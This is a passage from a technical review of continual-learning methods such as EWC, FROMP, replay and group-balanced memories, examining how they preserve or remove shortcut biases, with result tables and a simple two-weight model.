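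The two-weight model predicts this peak. The second task raises the shortcut weight from 0 to $2h/(h+\lambda F_s)$, and the third leaves a fraction $\lambda F_s/(h+\lambda F_s)$ of it. The weight after the third task is 0.32 when $\lambda F_s/h$ is 0.25, 0.5 when it is 1, and 0.32 again when it is 4. An intermediate penalty is therefore the worst choice for a shortcut that appears in the middle of a sequence, because it is weak enough for the model to learn the shortcut but strong enough to prevent later tasks from fully removing it.

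In the form of EWC that adds a penalty for every task, the total penalty also grows with the number of tasks. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from brain signals, describes networks that become practically frozen for this reason. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) reports that values of $\lambda$ tuned on six people did not work for the full sequence of 27. Neither study is about shortcuts, but if the same happens when the early tasks are biased, a $\lambda$ that seems harmless at first may later prevent the network from unlearning a shortcut. Online EWC avoids much of this growth when it averages the importance scores, as in Lee and colleagues' version.

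They also ran longer benchmarks in which the strength of the bias varied between tasks, and reported EWC's results for them. CIFAR-100S had ten tasks. CelebA had eight, with blond hair as the label and gender as the shortcut. The figures are percentages averaged over all tasks, using settings chosen for accuracy on the first three. Replay and DER stored 1,000 images for CIFAR-100S and 160 for CelebA.

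| Training | CIFAR-100S accuracy | CIFAR-100S BMR | CelebA accuracy | CelebA DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 20.5 | 52.9 | 94.6 | 27.0 |
| EWC | 41.1 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 28.4 |
| LWF | 67.8 | 28.3 | 95.5 | 29.4 |
| Replay | 61.3 | 29.2 | 94.8 | 27.1 |
| DER | 50.6 | 39.2 | 94.5 | 27.2 |

On CIFAR-100S, EWC was less biased than plain sequential training. These averages do not isolate bias transfer, because the tasks have shortcuts of their own and the networks differ greatly in how much they forgot, so they do not contradict the two-task results. If the plain network recognised some images and guessed among ten classes for the rest, about 43% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses, which change easily when an image loses its colour. The plain network's BMR also had a standard deviation of 11 points. On CelebA, EWC's DCA was 1.4 points higher than plain training's, which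 is within the variation between runs.

### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

Gu and Shi asked whether a network that has already learned one task picks up a new shortcut more readily than one trained from scratch. They named their index after the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one.

They first trained a network on eight broad categories from CIFAR-100, with no planted shortcut. In the second phase, it learned four new categories. Every image from two of them had the same magenta patch, 4 by 4 pixels, in the top left corner. For comparison, another network learned only the second phase, from random starting weights. The index has three parts, all measured on the two categories with the patch:

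- Adaptation delay is the number of passes through the data that the continual learner needs to reach 60% accuracy, minus the number the network trained from scratch needs.
- Performance deficit is the final accuracy of the network trained from scratch, minus that of the continual learner.
- Relative reliance compares how much accuracy each network loses when a black square covers the patch. It is the continual learner's loss minus the loss of the network trained from scratch.

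The warning sign is a continual learner that reaches the threshold much sooner, ends at least as high, and loses more accuracy when the patch is covered. Gu and Shi tested five methods, each with four random seeds. The table includes DER++, a version of DER that also trains on the stored labels.

| Training | Accuracy with patch (%) | Accuracy with patch covered (%) | Deficit (points) | Relative reliance (points) |
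|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second phase only | 62.8 | 60.8 | – | – |
| Plain sequential | 60.0 | 69.5 | 2.8 | −11.5 |
| Online EWC | 60.6 | 69.1 | 2.2 | −10.5 |
| DER++ | 60.1 | 67.6 | 2.7 | −9.5 |

The continual learners that reached 60% did so earlier than the network trained from scratch, but the other two warning signs of a shortcut were absent. The continual learners' final accuracy was slightly lower, and it rose when the patch was covered. Gu and Shi conclude that the patch distracted these networks rather than serving as a shortcut, and suggest that the first phase had taught the networks to rely on more meaningful features. This might explain why they ignored the patch, but it is less clear why the patch lowered their accuracy, since every training image in those two categories had it.

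The patch was also a poor shortcut because it could narrow the answer to two categories but not show which was correct. Even the network trained from scratch lost only two points of accuracy without it, less than the standard deviation on the covered images.

The results are even weaker evidence about the effect of EWC's penalty. EWC and plain sequential training differ by about a point or less on every measure in the table, well within the variation between runs. Their accuracy on the first phase's categories was also similar, at 69.1% and 68.4%, so there seems to have been little forgetting for the penalty to prevent. The difference from the network trained from scratch probably comes from the earlier training.

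The patch first appears in the second phase, so the experiment tests whether the model learns a new shortcut more than whether it returns to an old one. The same index could measure persistence if the patch appeared in both phases but was uninformative in the second.

### What can be inferred for FROMP

Neither study tested FROMP. The closest methods in Lee and colleagues' study are LWF and DER, which also penalise changes in outputs.

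The effect probably runs in the same direction in FROMP. Lee and colleagues found forward transfer of shortcuts with penalties on weights, penalties on outputs, replay and reserved weights, and in each case it mostly grew with stability. Transfer therefore seems to depend on how much old behaviour a method keeps, regardless of how the method keeps it. A large $\tau$ in FROMP should preserve more of an old shortcut, and a small one should leave earlier tasks more exposed to a new shortcut.

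The size of the effect is much harder to predict. LWF and DER both hold outputs steady, yet their BMRs on the ten CIFAR-100S tasks differ by 11 points. Unlike both methods, FROMP also favours uncertain examples. As in the two-weight model, the effect of favouring them would depend on whether the memory contains exceptions, such as greyscale images from a class that is mostly in colour, and on whether the old network classified those exceptions correctly.

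Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, make a related argument about methods that keep a network attending to the same parts of an image. These methods take their targets from the network's own earlier state, so if it was already attending to a spurious feature, later training reinforces the mistake. FROMP also takes its targets from an earlier state of the network, but they are predictions rather than attention maps.

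Elisha and colleagues replaced most of these targets with regions showing features typical of each class, such as a bird's curved beak. A language model proposed the features and a segmentation model located them. On Split ImageNet-100C, their method reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for a method that preserves the network's own attention maps and 51.4% for BGS, Lee and colleagues' remedy. The new targets also bring in knowledge from two large pretrained models, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from no longer copying the old network.

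## When the protected model is sound, and when a corrected shortcut returns

The penalty in EWC or FROMP can limit what a sound network learns from biased data, but if the protected network is biased, the penalty works against any data meant to correct it. Protecting an already corrected network should in principle also limit what it learns from biased data, but there is less evidence for that.

### Sound starting models and biased data

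A network trained without labels cannot have learned to predict a label from the background, so it may be a good model to protect when the labelled data are biased. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Improves the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Methods under Transfer* (Ovsianas, Ramapuram and colleagues, 2022) tests this with DINO, a way of training image networks without labels. A student network learns to predict a teacher network's output for a differently altered copy of the same image. The student's output is a probability distribution, so EWC can treat it like a classifier's predictions. Ovsianas and colleagues computed Fisher values from 10,000 ImageNet images, then fine-tuned the network on Waterbirds and CelebA with EWC's penalty.

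Waterbirds has four groups, because each of the two types of bird can appear over land or water. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. A network that relies on the background does badly on the mismatched groups, which are waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for a vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50.

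| Fine-tuning | ViT, Waterbirds | ViT, CelebA | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70.5 | 41.2 | 62.6 | 40.6 |
| EWC | 75.4 | 43.2 | 60.9 | 41.9 |
| Adjusted EWC | 71.0 | 43.9 | 60.3 | 41.9 |
| Equal pull on all weights | 72.4 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 38.2 |

EWC raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by nearly five points, clearly more than the variation between runs. The two-point gain on CelebA is less certain, and EWC made ResNet-50 slightly worse on Waterbirds. Even with the penalty, the networks correctly classified fewer than half of the images in the worst CelebA group, so they still relied heavily on the shortcut. This may be partly because the penalty covers only the pretrained part of the network. The new output layer learns from biased labels alone, and the pretrained features probably encode backgrounds as well as birds.

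The adjusted version came out of a separate test of how well the penalty preserves the old network. Ovsianas and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on CIFAR-10 and then measured its accuracy on ImageNet again. A strong equal pull on all weights fully restored the original 77%, but EWC never got above about 73%. Many of the transformer's Fisher values were tiny or exactly zero, which left those weights free to drift. Mixing in the average Fisher value $\bar F$ solves this:

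$$F_\alpha = (1-\alpha)F+\alpha\bar F$$

With this change, the penalty gave a better balance between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 than either of the other two. But on Waterbirds it lost nearly all of EWC's gain. A penalty that preserves more of the old network's accuracy does not necessarily protect better against a shortcut.

The results are stronger for text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on Amazon reviews and online comments. They filtered the training data so that every review containing "book" was positive, every review containing "movie" was negative, and every comment containing "people" was toxic. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the words closest to "movie" in the model's internal features from "film" and "music" to words like "disappointing" and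 "flawed".

Their remedy is a family of methods called NFL, short for "don't forget your language", which limit how far the model can move from its pretrained state. One version penalises changes in all weights equally. Another penalises changes in the features the model computes for each word of the new training texts and, unlike FROMP, needs no stored examples. Two others freeze the language model. One of these trains only an output layer, and the other also trains a prompt.

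The table compares accuracy on texts where the planted link holds with accuracy on texts that contain the planted words but come from data without that link. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Reviews, link holds | Reviews, no planted link | Comments, link holds | Comments, no planted link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
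| Frozen model with learned prompt | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Penalty on features | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuning on data without the planted link | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The weight penalty recovered about 90% of the accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning had lost on reviews, and more than that on comments. It also did better than the plain frozen model, whose features cannot adapt to the task and whose output layer can still associate "movie" with negative reviews. The penalty lets the features improve a little while keeping "movie" away from the negative words.

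These results depend on anchoring to a model that is largely free of the shortcut. Chew and colleagues assume that the pretrained model meets this condition because it has never seen the task's labels, and they leave aside biases from the pretraining text. The assumption holds in their experiment, where they added the shortcuts during fine-tuning, but it would not hold for a stereotype that the model had already learned from the web.

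### Biased models and corrective data

A biased model is a worse anchor, but it may still have learned a lot worth keeping. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2021) used EWC while correcting models trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The models read a claim and some text from Wikipedia, and decide whether the text supports the claim, refutes it or does not give enough information. The wording of some claims predicts their label, so a model can often guess the answer without using the Wikipedia text.

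For the correction, Thorne and Vlachos used a dataset in which each claim appears twice, once with a passage that supports it and once with a passage that refutes it. A model that read only the claim would give the same answer both times and get at most half of the examples right. They trained on about 700 of these examples and tested on the rest. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they corrected two versions of ESIM, an older type of network. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

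| Model | FEVER: before | No penalty | EWC | Paired claims: before | No penalty | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 79.9 | 70.8 | 74.6 | 68.4 | 74.2 | 73.2 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 80.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| BERT | 86.9 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 74.8 | 87.1 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa | 88.1 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 91.0 | 89.6 |

Without EWC, correcting BERT lowered its accuracy on FEVER from 87% to 79%. With EWC, accuracy fell only to 82%, and BERT kept 84% of its improvement on the paired claims. The improvement it lost was two points, well outside the variation between runs. RoBERTa kept 89% of its improvement, and one version of ESIM improved slightly more with EWC than without. Across the four models, EWC prevented between 42% and 47% of the forgetting.

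The penalty did not restore the bias because it has no effect until the weights move. At the start of the correction its gradient is zero, so only the corrective examples push on the model. As the weights move away, the penalty slows them down, and they settle somewhere between the old model and the fully corrected one. In the two-weight model, the share of the correction that survives is

$$\frac{h}{h+\lambda F_s}$$

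where $h$ is now the curvature of the corrective data's loss. Most of the correction survives as long as $\lambda F_s$ is much smaller than $h$. Thorne and Vlachos made this likely by choosing the $\lambda$ that gave the best accuracy on held-out corrective examples. The chosen value was $10^7$, but they used the empirical Fisher, which can be extremely small for a confident model.

Much of what the penalty preserved also had little to do with the shortcut. The paired claims never have the label "not enough information", so a model trained only on them tends to forget that label, which Thorne and Vlachos attribute to the change in the mix of labels. EWC could therefore protect the useful ability to recognise that label without protecting the habit of guessing from the claim.

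If the original data are still available, mixing in the corrective examples may work just as well. RoBERTa trained on both sets together scored 87.0% on the paired claims, and its FEVER score did not drop. Mixing was much less effective for BERT, which scored 79.2% on the paired claims, presumably because the corrective examples made up less than 1% of the mixture.

Thorne and Vlachos also corrected ESIM models trained on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Teaching a model numerical reasoning lowered its MultiNLI accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4% without EWC and to 76.8% with it, although the model needed more corrective examples with EWC. In a second test, on antonyms, every corrective example was labelled "contradiction". Without EWC, the model learned to answer "contradiction" to everything, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell almost to chance. With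 a suitable EWC penalty, it lost less accuracy on MultiNLI and still scored nearly 100% on the antonyms. That score is weak evidence of a real correction, because a model that always answers "contradiction" would do just as well.

### Protecting the groups that a shortcut favours

The choice of data for the Fisher values also matters. In *BM-CL*, Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2025) first trained a network normally and sorted the groups by accuracy. They then trained it to improve on the weak groups, with a penalty to protect its performance on the strong ones. In Waterbirds, the strong groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the penalty protects performance on exactly the pictures whose background indicates the right answer. In the two-weight model, pictures like these gave the snow weight four times as much protection as the animal weight.

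They combined EWC with two existing corrections. ReSample shows the network the rarer groups more often, and GroupDRO focuses training on the group with the highest error. In CelebA, the network had to recognise blond hair, with gender as the shortcut. The table gives percentage accuracies on the groups where ordinary training did best and worst.

| Training | Waterbirds, best group | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, best group | CelebA, worst group |
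|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 | 72.8 | 99.3 | 46.1 |
| ReSample | 94.9 | 85.5 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| ReSample and EWC | 99.3 | 78.5 | 93.6 | 82.2 |
| GroupDRO | 98.6 | 82.6 | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| GroupDRO and EWC | 99.0 | 81.2 | 95.9 | 75.2 |

On Waterbirds, Mansilla and colleagues found that ReSample improved the worst group less than half as much with EWC as without it. On CelebA, the worst group did slightly better with EWC under both corrections, but the differences were within the variation between runs. The versions without EWC apparently also skip the first stage of ordinary training, so the EWC penalty may not explain the whole difference.

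A test that varied the penalty strength gives clearer evidence. It used GroupDRO with the output penalty LWF, applied here to the strong groups. With the shortest first stage, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set fell from 81.7% with no penalty to 72.7% with the strongest, while best-group accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. With a first stage three times as long, worst-group accuracy still fell from 82.2% to 77.5%.

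In the two-weight model, switching from snow to the animal leaves the outputs for wolves on snow and huskies on grass unchanged, so a penalty on outputs doesn't hinder the correction. In the real network, a stronger penalty clearly held the correction back. Birds and backgrounds vary far more than the model's two features, so switching from background to bird probably changes many protected outputs.

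### Biases that return after correction

The winter pictures, which again show every wolf on snow, could undo the wildlife group's correction. Something similar happens when people reduce gender bias in a language model and then fine-tune it for a particular task. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) applied three correction methods to seven models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three methods reduced bias as measured on the models themselves, before any fine-tuning.

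Kaneko and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models and their corrected versions, and measured bias every 500 steps. For one task, predicting people's occupations from short biographies, they measured bias as the gap in accuracy between men and women. On this task and two others, bias increased during fine-tuning in both the corrected and the original models. The training texts contained many more masculine words than feminine ones, so the models had plenty of opportunity to relearn a bias.

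Jin and colleagues argued in 2021 that corrected models stay less biased after fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues point out that this study covered only one model and two datasets. Part of the rise in bias that Kaneko and colleagues found during fine-tuning may come from learning the task, because fine-tuning trains a new output layer, and a classifier that has not yet learned to recognise occupations can hardly recognise men's occupations better than women's. In some cases the corrected model was more biased than the original even early in fine-tuning, which suggests that the correction had never affected the behaviour they measured.

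Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) make the comparison with the original model explicit in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They study language models that change their answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin tried four versions, which match the model's outputs, internal activations, attention patterns, or how often it gives the suggested answer. They then fine-tuned each corrected model for 125 steps on ordinary instructions and answers.

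The table shows how often a wrong hint changed an answer that the model got right without it, in per cent.

| Earlier training | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0 | 58.9 | 55.5 | 69.9 |
| Matching outputs | 11.6 | 18.5 | 35.0 | 49.2 |
| Matching activations | 24.1 | 33.0 | 23.6 | 43.4 |
| Matching attention | 25.7 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 42.7 |
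| Matching answer rates | 9.1 | 19.9 | 4.2 | 19.2 |

Every corrected model followed wrong hints more often after fine-tuning, but so did the original models. Relative to the original model before fine-tuning, the corrected versions of Gemma lost 19% to 45% of their improvement. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted the original model's increase, the remaining loss for Gemma was indistinguishable from zero. The largest remaining loss was 16%, for the Llama model trained to match activations, and that estimate is also uncertain. All the corrected models still followed wrong hints much less often than the original models.

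How much of the relapse seems to be general drift depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. The rate at which the Llama model trained to match answer rates followed wrong hints rose by 15 percentage points, almost the same as the original model's 14. But its odds of following a wrong hint rose more than fivefold, while the original model's odds less than doubled. Some corrected models also worsened more than the original on types of hint that the consistency training had not covered.

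### Penalties as a defence against relapse

Neither Kaneko and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues tested a penalty for keeping the corrected model in place. A closer test comes from Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*. They corrected gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa, and during later fine-tuning penalised changes to the attention heads, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. Their method, ProSocialTuning, minimises

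$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{a_j}{\sum_{k\in S}a_k}\,\|\theta_j-\theta_j^{\text{corr}}\|^2$$

where $S$ contains the heads that contributed less to the bias after the correction, $n$ is the total number of heads, $\theta_j^{\text{corr}}$ are the corrected weights of head $j$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The penalty has the same form as EWC's, but the importance $a_j$ comes from the new task, not the old one. To estimate it, Liu and colleagues first fine-tune the model without the penalty, then measure how much random noise each weight can tolerate before the new task suffers.

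They measured how often BERT preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, where 50% means no preference. The corrected model scored 53.2%. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on three tasks raised this to between 54.5% and 54.9%. With the penalty, the scores were 53.6% on sentence similarity, 54.0% on a task like MultiNLI, and 54.7% on occupations. On occupations, the penalty hardly changed this score, but the gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 1.3 to 0.3 points.

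The penalty slightly reduced accuracy on all three tasks. The correction itself had already caused a larger loss, lowering accuracy on occupations from 72.2% to 66.8%.

Choosing the right heads seems to matter more than weighting them. On sentence similarity, where lower scores mean less bias, the method scored 0.177, compared with 0.180 when the chosen heads had equal weight and 0.216 when the heads were random. These differences call for some caution, because the same method scored 0.169 on this task in the main experiment, where fine-tuning without a penalty scored 0.184. The results suggest that a penalty can slow the return of a bias, but they provide little evidence about EWC's way of measuring importance.

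Lee and colleagues' results on backward transfer give some reason to expect EWC to help, since stronger penalties gave an unbiased first task better protection from a biased second one. But their network had not learned the shortcut before, whereas a corrected network may have kept parts of it. EWC's protection depends on which parts remain. In the deeper version of the two-weight model, one weight $a_s$ detects snow and another, $w_s$, connects it to the answer. Their Fisher values are

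$$F_{a_s} = \Lambda(w_sx_s)^2, \qquad F_{w_s} = \Lambda(a_sx_s)^2$$

A correction can remove the effect of snow by setting either weight to zero, or both. With $x_s = \pm 2$, this gives:

| What the correction removed | $a_s$ | $w_s$ | Fisher value of $a_s$ | Fisher value of $w_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The connection | 1 | 0 | 0 | $4\Lambda$ |
| The detector | 0 | 2 | $16\Lambda$ | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

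If the correction removed only one of the two weights, EWC resists restoring it, and the shortcut stays off as long as the penalty is strong enough. If the correction removed both, EWC protects neither. The shortcut would then return slowly at first, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, but the penalty would not stop it. The group also needs to compute the Fisher values on pictures that contain snow or grass, because the values are all zero when $x_s = 0$.

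Gupta and colleagues found signs that a correction can leave much of the old mechanism in place. They replaced the activity of a few attention heads known to carry hints with those heads' activity on the same question without a hint. This fixed between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors in the corrected models, much as it did in the original ones. EWC might therefore still be able to protect the old mechanism, but they did not compute Fisher values for these models.

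FROMP's protection would depend on the stored pictures. Suppose the corrected two-weight model has weights $(4.5, 0)$. If the group stores only wolves on snow and huskies on grass, the old weights $(0.5, 2)$ give the same outputs, so the penalty does nothing to prevent a return to the shortcut. Adding a husky on snow rules this out, because the corrected model classifies it as a husky and the old model does not. Storing the same picture did harm when FROMP copied the biased model's answer. The group would now have to choose such pictures deliberately, because the corrected model is equally certain about all four kinds of picture and FROMP would not favour this one.

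A penalty that anchors later training to the corrected model would also tend to preserve any faults in the correction. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, consistency training made models ignore correct hints about as much as wrong ones. The models trained to match activations or attention also resisted wrong hints much less when the hint came after the answer options.

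## Changes to the penalty, the memory and the training signal

Neither EWC nor FROMP can detect whether the wildlife group's network recognises wolves or snow. Researchers have tried to supply the missing information by balancing the stored examples, changing what the training loss rewards, or suppressing features that look like shortcuts. Most of this work builds on replay, so claims about how well it would work with EWC and FROMP are partly inference.

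### Balancing the memory with shortcut labels

Lee and colleagues followed their study of bias transfer with a simple remedy, group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS). It requires a shortcut label for every training image, such as "snow" or "grass", and has two stages:

1. While the network learns the tasks with any continual learning method, BGS fills a memory with equal numbers of images from every combination of task, class and shortcut. Once the memory is full, an image from a rare combination replaces one from the most common combination.
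2. BGS then retrains only the network's last layer, using the true labels of the stored images.

If the memory had room for 100 daytime pictures, the wildlife group would store 25 of each animal on each background. Snow would then be equally common behind each animal, so it would not help the retrained layer tell them apart.

BGS has been tested directly with EWC. The table shows percentages for the longer CIFAR-100S and CelebA sequences. Lower BMR and DCA mean less reliance on the shortcut. The memory held 1,000 images for CIFAR-100S and 160 for CelebA, or twice as many where noted.

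| Training | CIFAR-100S accuracy | CIFAR-100S BMR | CelebA accuracy | CelebA DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 41.1 | 46.2 | 95.0 | 28.4 |
| EWC and BGS | 47.5 | 37.2 | 88.5 | 16.0 |
| EWC and BGS, double memory | 49.8 | 31.9 | 89.7 | 16.7 |
| LWF and BGS | 70.5 | 20.6 | 94.9 | 25.5 |
| Replay and BGS | 60.8 | 21.8 | 94.5 | 26.4 |

On CIFAR-100S, BGS made EWC both more accurate and less biased. On CelebA, it cut EWC's DCA by 12 points but also lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Some loss is expected if the test faces include few blond men, because guessing hair colour from gender then improves accuracy. Adding BGS to replay on CelebA lowered accuracy very little, but it also barely improved the DCA.

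EWC normally stores no examples, so some of the gain on CIFAR-100S probably comes from having old images to retrain on rather than from balancing them. Lee and colleagues did not retrain EWC's last layer on an unbalanced memory, which would have shown how much the balancing adds. If the group may keep 1,000 labelled images, replay with BGS does better than EWC with BGS on both CIFAR-100S measures.

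Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the shared layers may also stay biased, because BGS retrains only the last layer. They add that a balanced memory is hard to build when a task has several shortcuts, or one that varies continuously, like the depth of the snow.

### Why balancing needs exceptions

Suppose 1,000 daytime pictures include only five huskies on snow and five wolves on grass. A memory that aims for 25 pictures of each combination of animal and background ends up with 25 of each common combination and five of each rare one. The memory is still far from balanced, but the background matches the animal in 50 of its 60 pictures, or 83%, compared with 99% in the full batch.

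If the batch contains no exceptions, two of the four quotas stay empty. In the two-weight model, the weights $(0.5, 2)$, which rely on snow, and $(4.5, 0)$, which ignore it, then fit the memory equally well, so retraining on it does not favour either. Upweighting rare pictures in the loss also fails, because there are none to upweight. No task in ConCon contains an exception to its own shortcut, and BGS stayed close to chance there.

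The information has to come from another source. The group could photograph huskies on snow, or start from a pretrained network that ignores the shortcut, which worked for Lesort's coloured squares. Generated pictures might also supply the information, but they can introduce a new shortcut. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) describes networks that replay synthetic images of old classes, learn to tell synthetic from real, and then assign real images to the new classes.

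### Finding exceptions without shortcut labels

Shortcut labels are expensive, and nobody can add them for a shortcut that has gone unnoticed. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, propose a method that does without them, called Learning without Shortcuts (LwS). For each task, it works as follows:

1. A frozen pretrained network computes features for the training images. Within each class, a clustering algorithm sorts the images into eight clusters, which stand in for the unknown shortcut groups.
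2. The network being trained learns to predict both the label and the cluster. Images from small clusters with large errors count for more.
3. After five passes through the data, LwS records the loss on each image. It divides the range of losses into equal intervals and fills the memory with the same number of images from each.
4. During later tasks, the network trains on the stored images with their true labels, while a penalty keeps its cluster predictions on them close to the old ones.

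The weight in the second step, for a cluster $c$ with $N_c$ images, is

$$\omega_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\,\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in c}\left[\ell_{\text{label}}(x,y)+\gamma\,\ell_{\text{cluster}}(x,c)\right]$$

where $\ell_{\text{label}}$ and $\ell_{\text{cluster}}$ are the losses on the two predictions and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the second.

The third step relies on networks learning shortcuts early in training, when images that fit the shortcut have a low loss and exceptions have a high one. In the two-weight model with weights $(0.5, 2)$, the loss is 0.01 for a wolf on snow, 0.08 for a wolf on thin snow and 3.5 for a husky on snow. Dividing this range into two or more equal intervals always puts the husky in the top interval. FROMP's ranking would put the wolf on thin snow first.

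Capitani and colleagues tested LwS on three sequences of tasks. Two had eight CelebA tasks, each predicting a different facial attribute, with gender as the shortcut. The third had four tasks on detecting tumours in tissue images, with the hospital as the shortcut. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. Every method except plain training used a memory of 1,024 images.

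| Training | CelebA, first sequence | CelebA, second sequence | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 14.9 | 8.1 | 48.5 |
| DER++ | 21.8 | 18.0 | 53.4 |
| BGS, with shortcut labels | 55.7 | 56.6 | 77.6 |
| LwS, without shortcut labels | 58.8 | 50.9 | 80.4 |

LwS did about as well as BGS without needing the shortcut to be specified. On faces, though, its accuracy on the worst group was still little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

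Nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of stored images. In a separate comparison on the first CelebA sequence, LwS scored 57.0% with its own memory and 17.9% with a random one. By the end of eight tasks, a random memory of this size has room for 128 images per task, of which only about six would be exceptions. Giving all clusters equal weight lowered scores by only two to six points.

*Learning without Prejudices*, a 2023 method by Jeon and colleagues, is designed to forget biased features and keep the rest. In the same tests it scored 19.4%, 13.4% and 54.4%, about the same as DER++.

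LwS still depends on having exceptions to store, and in these experiments they made up 5% of each task's images. Labelling errors could also cause trouble, because a wolf labelled "husky" has a high loss too, so the memory would fill with mistakes as readily as with informative exceptions. Capitani and colleagues did not combine LwS with EWC or FROMP.

### Rewarding rules that hold in every task

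Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) changes the training loss instead of the memory. It trains the model to use features for which the best prediction is the same in every environment, where each environment is a batch of data collected under different conditions. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) adapts IRM to environments that arrive one after another and includes EWC in its comparison.

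The main test uses coloured digits. The network must classify each digit as even or odd, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that recognised every digit correctly would match only 75% of them. Colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% at test time. A network that relies on colour scores higher in training than one that recognises every digit, then gets 90% of the test images wrong.

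The usual form of IRM adds a penalty to the loss $R^e$ of each environment $e$:

$$\sum_e\left[R^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R^e(wf)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The network's score $f$ is multiplied by a number $w$. If scaling all the scores up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to $w$ is not zero at $w = 1$, and the penalty is positive.

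Colour fails this test when both environments are present. If a colour-based network gives a score of $s$ to the label associated with the colour, and that label is correct in a fraction $a$ of cases, the derivative is $s\,(\sigma(s)-a)$. This is zero if the network's confidence $\sigma(s)$ equals $a$, which requires a score of 2.20 in one environment and 1.39 in the other, so no single score works in both. A network that uses the digits is right 75% of the time in each environment, so a score of 1.10 works in both.

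When the environments arrive in sequence, the network can satisfy the penalty with a colour score of 2.20 in one and then switch to 1.39 in the next. This removes the comparison between environments that would expose colour as a shortcut. Alesiani and colleagues try to restore this comparison by carrying a probability distribution over the weights from one environment to the next, as VCL does, and penalising departures from it. They developed three versions. The table shows accuracy in per cent after two environments, averaged over five runs.

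| Training | Training environments | Test, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 86.4 | 12.7 |
| EWC | 87.4 | 15.7 |
| Ordinary IRM, in sequence | 85.3 | 9.9 |
| VCL | 89.3 | 24.9 |
| Continual IRM (C-BVIRM) | 71.3 | 29.6 |
| Continual IRM (C-VIRMG) | 69.1 | 27.9 |
| Continual IRM (C-VIRMv1) | 51.4 | 46.0 |
| Perfect reader of digits | 75.0 | 75.0 |

EWC relied almost entirely on colour. Its three-point lead over plain training is within the variation between runs. This result gives little evidence about whether EWC entrenches shortcuts, because colour predicted the same labels in both training environments and nothing in training pushed either network to stop using it.

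C-VIRMv1, the best continual version, reached 46.0% accuracy on the test, three times EWC's score. But its training accuracy was only 51.4%, and a network that ignored the image would score about 50% on both. C-VIRMv1 therefore seems to have stopped using colour without learning to read the digits. The other two versions learned more but still did far worse than guessing when the colours reversed. After ten environments, C-VIRMv1's test accuracy fell to 31.0%.

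The theoretical argument for the method is also weaker than it looks. Alesiani and colleagues show that penalising departures from the old distribution over weights restricts the new one to weights that had nonzero probability after training on earlier environments. But their implementation uses Gaussians, which give every setting of the weights some probability, so this restriction excludes none.

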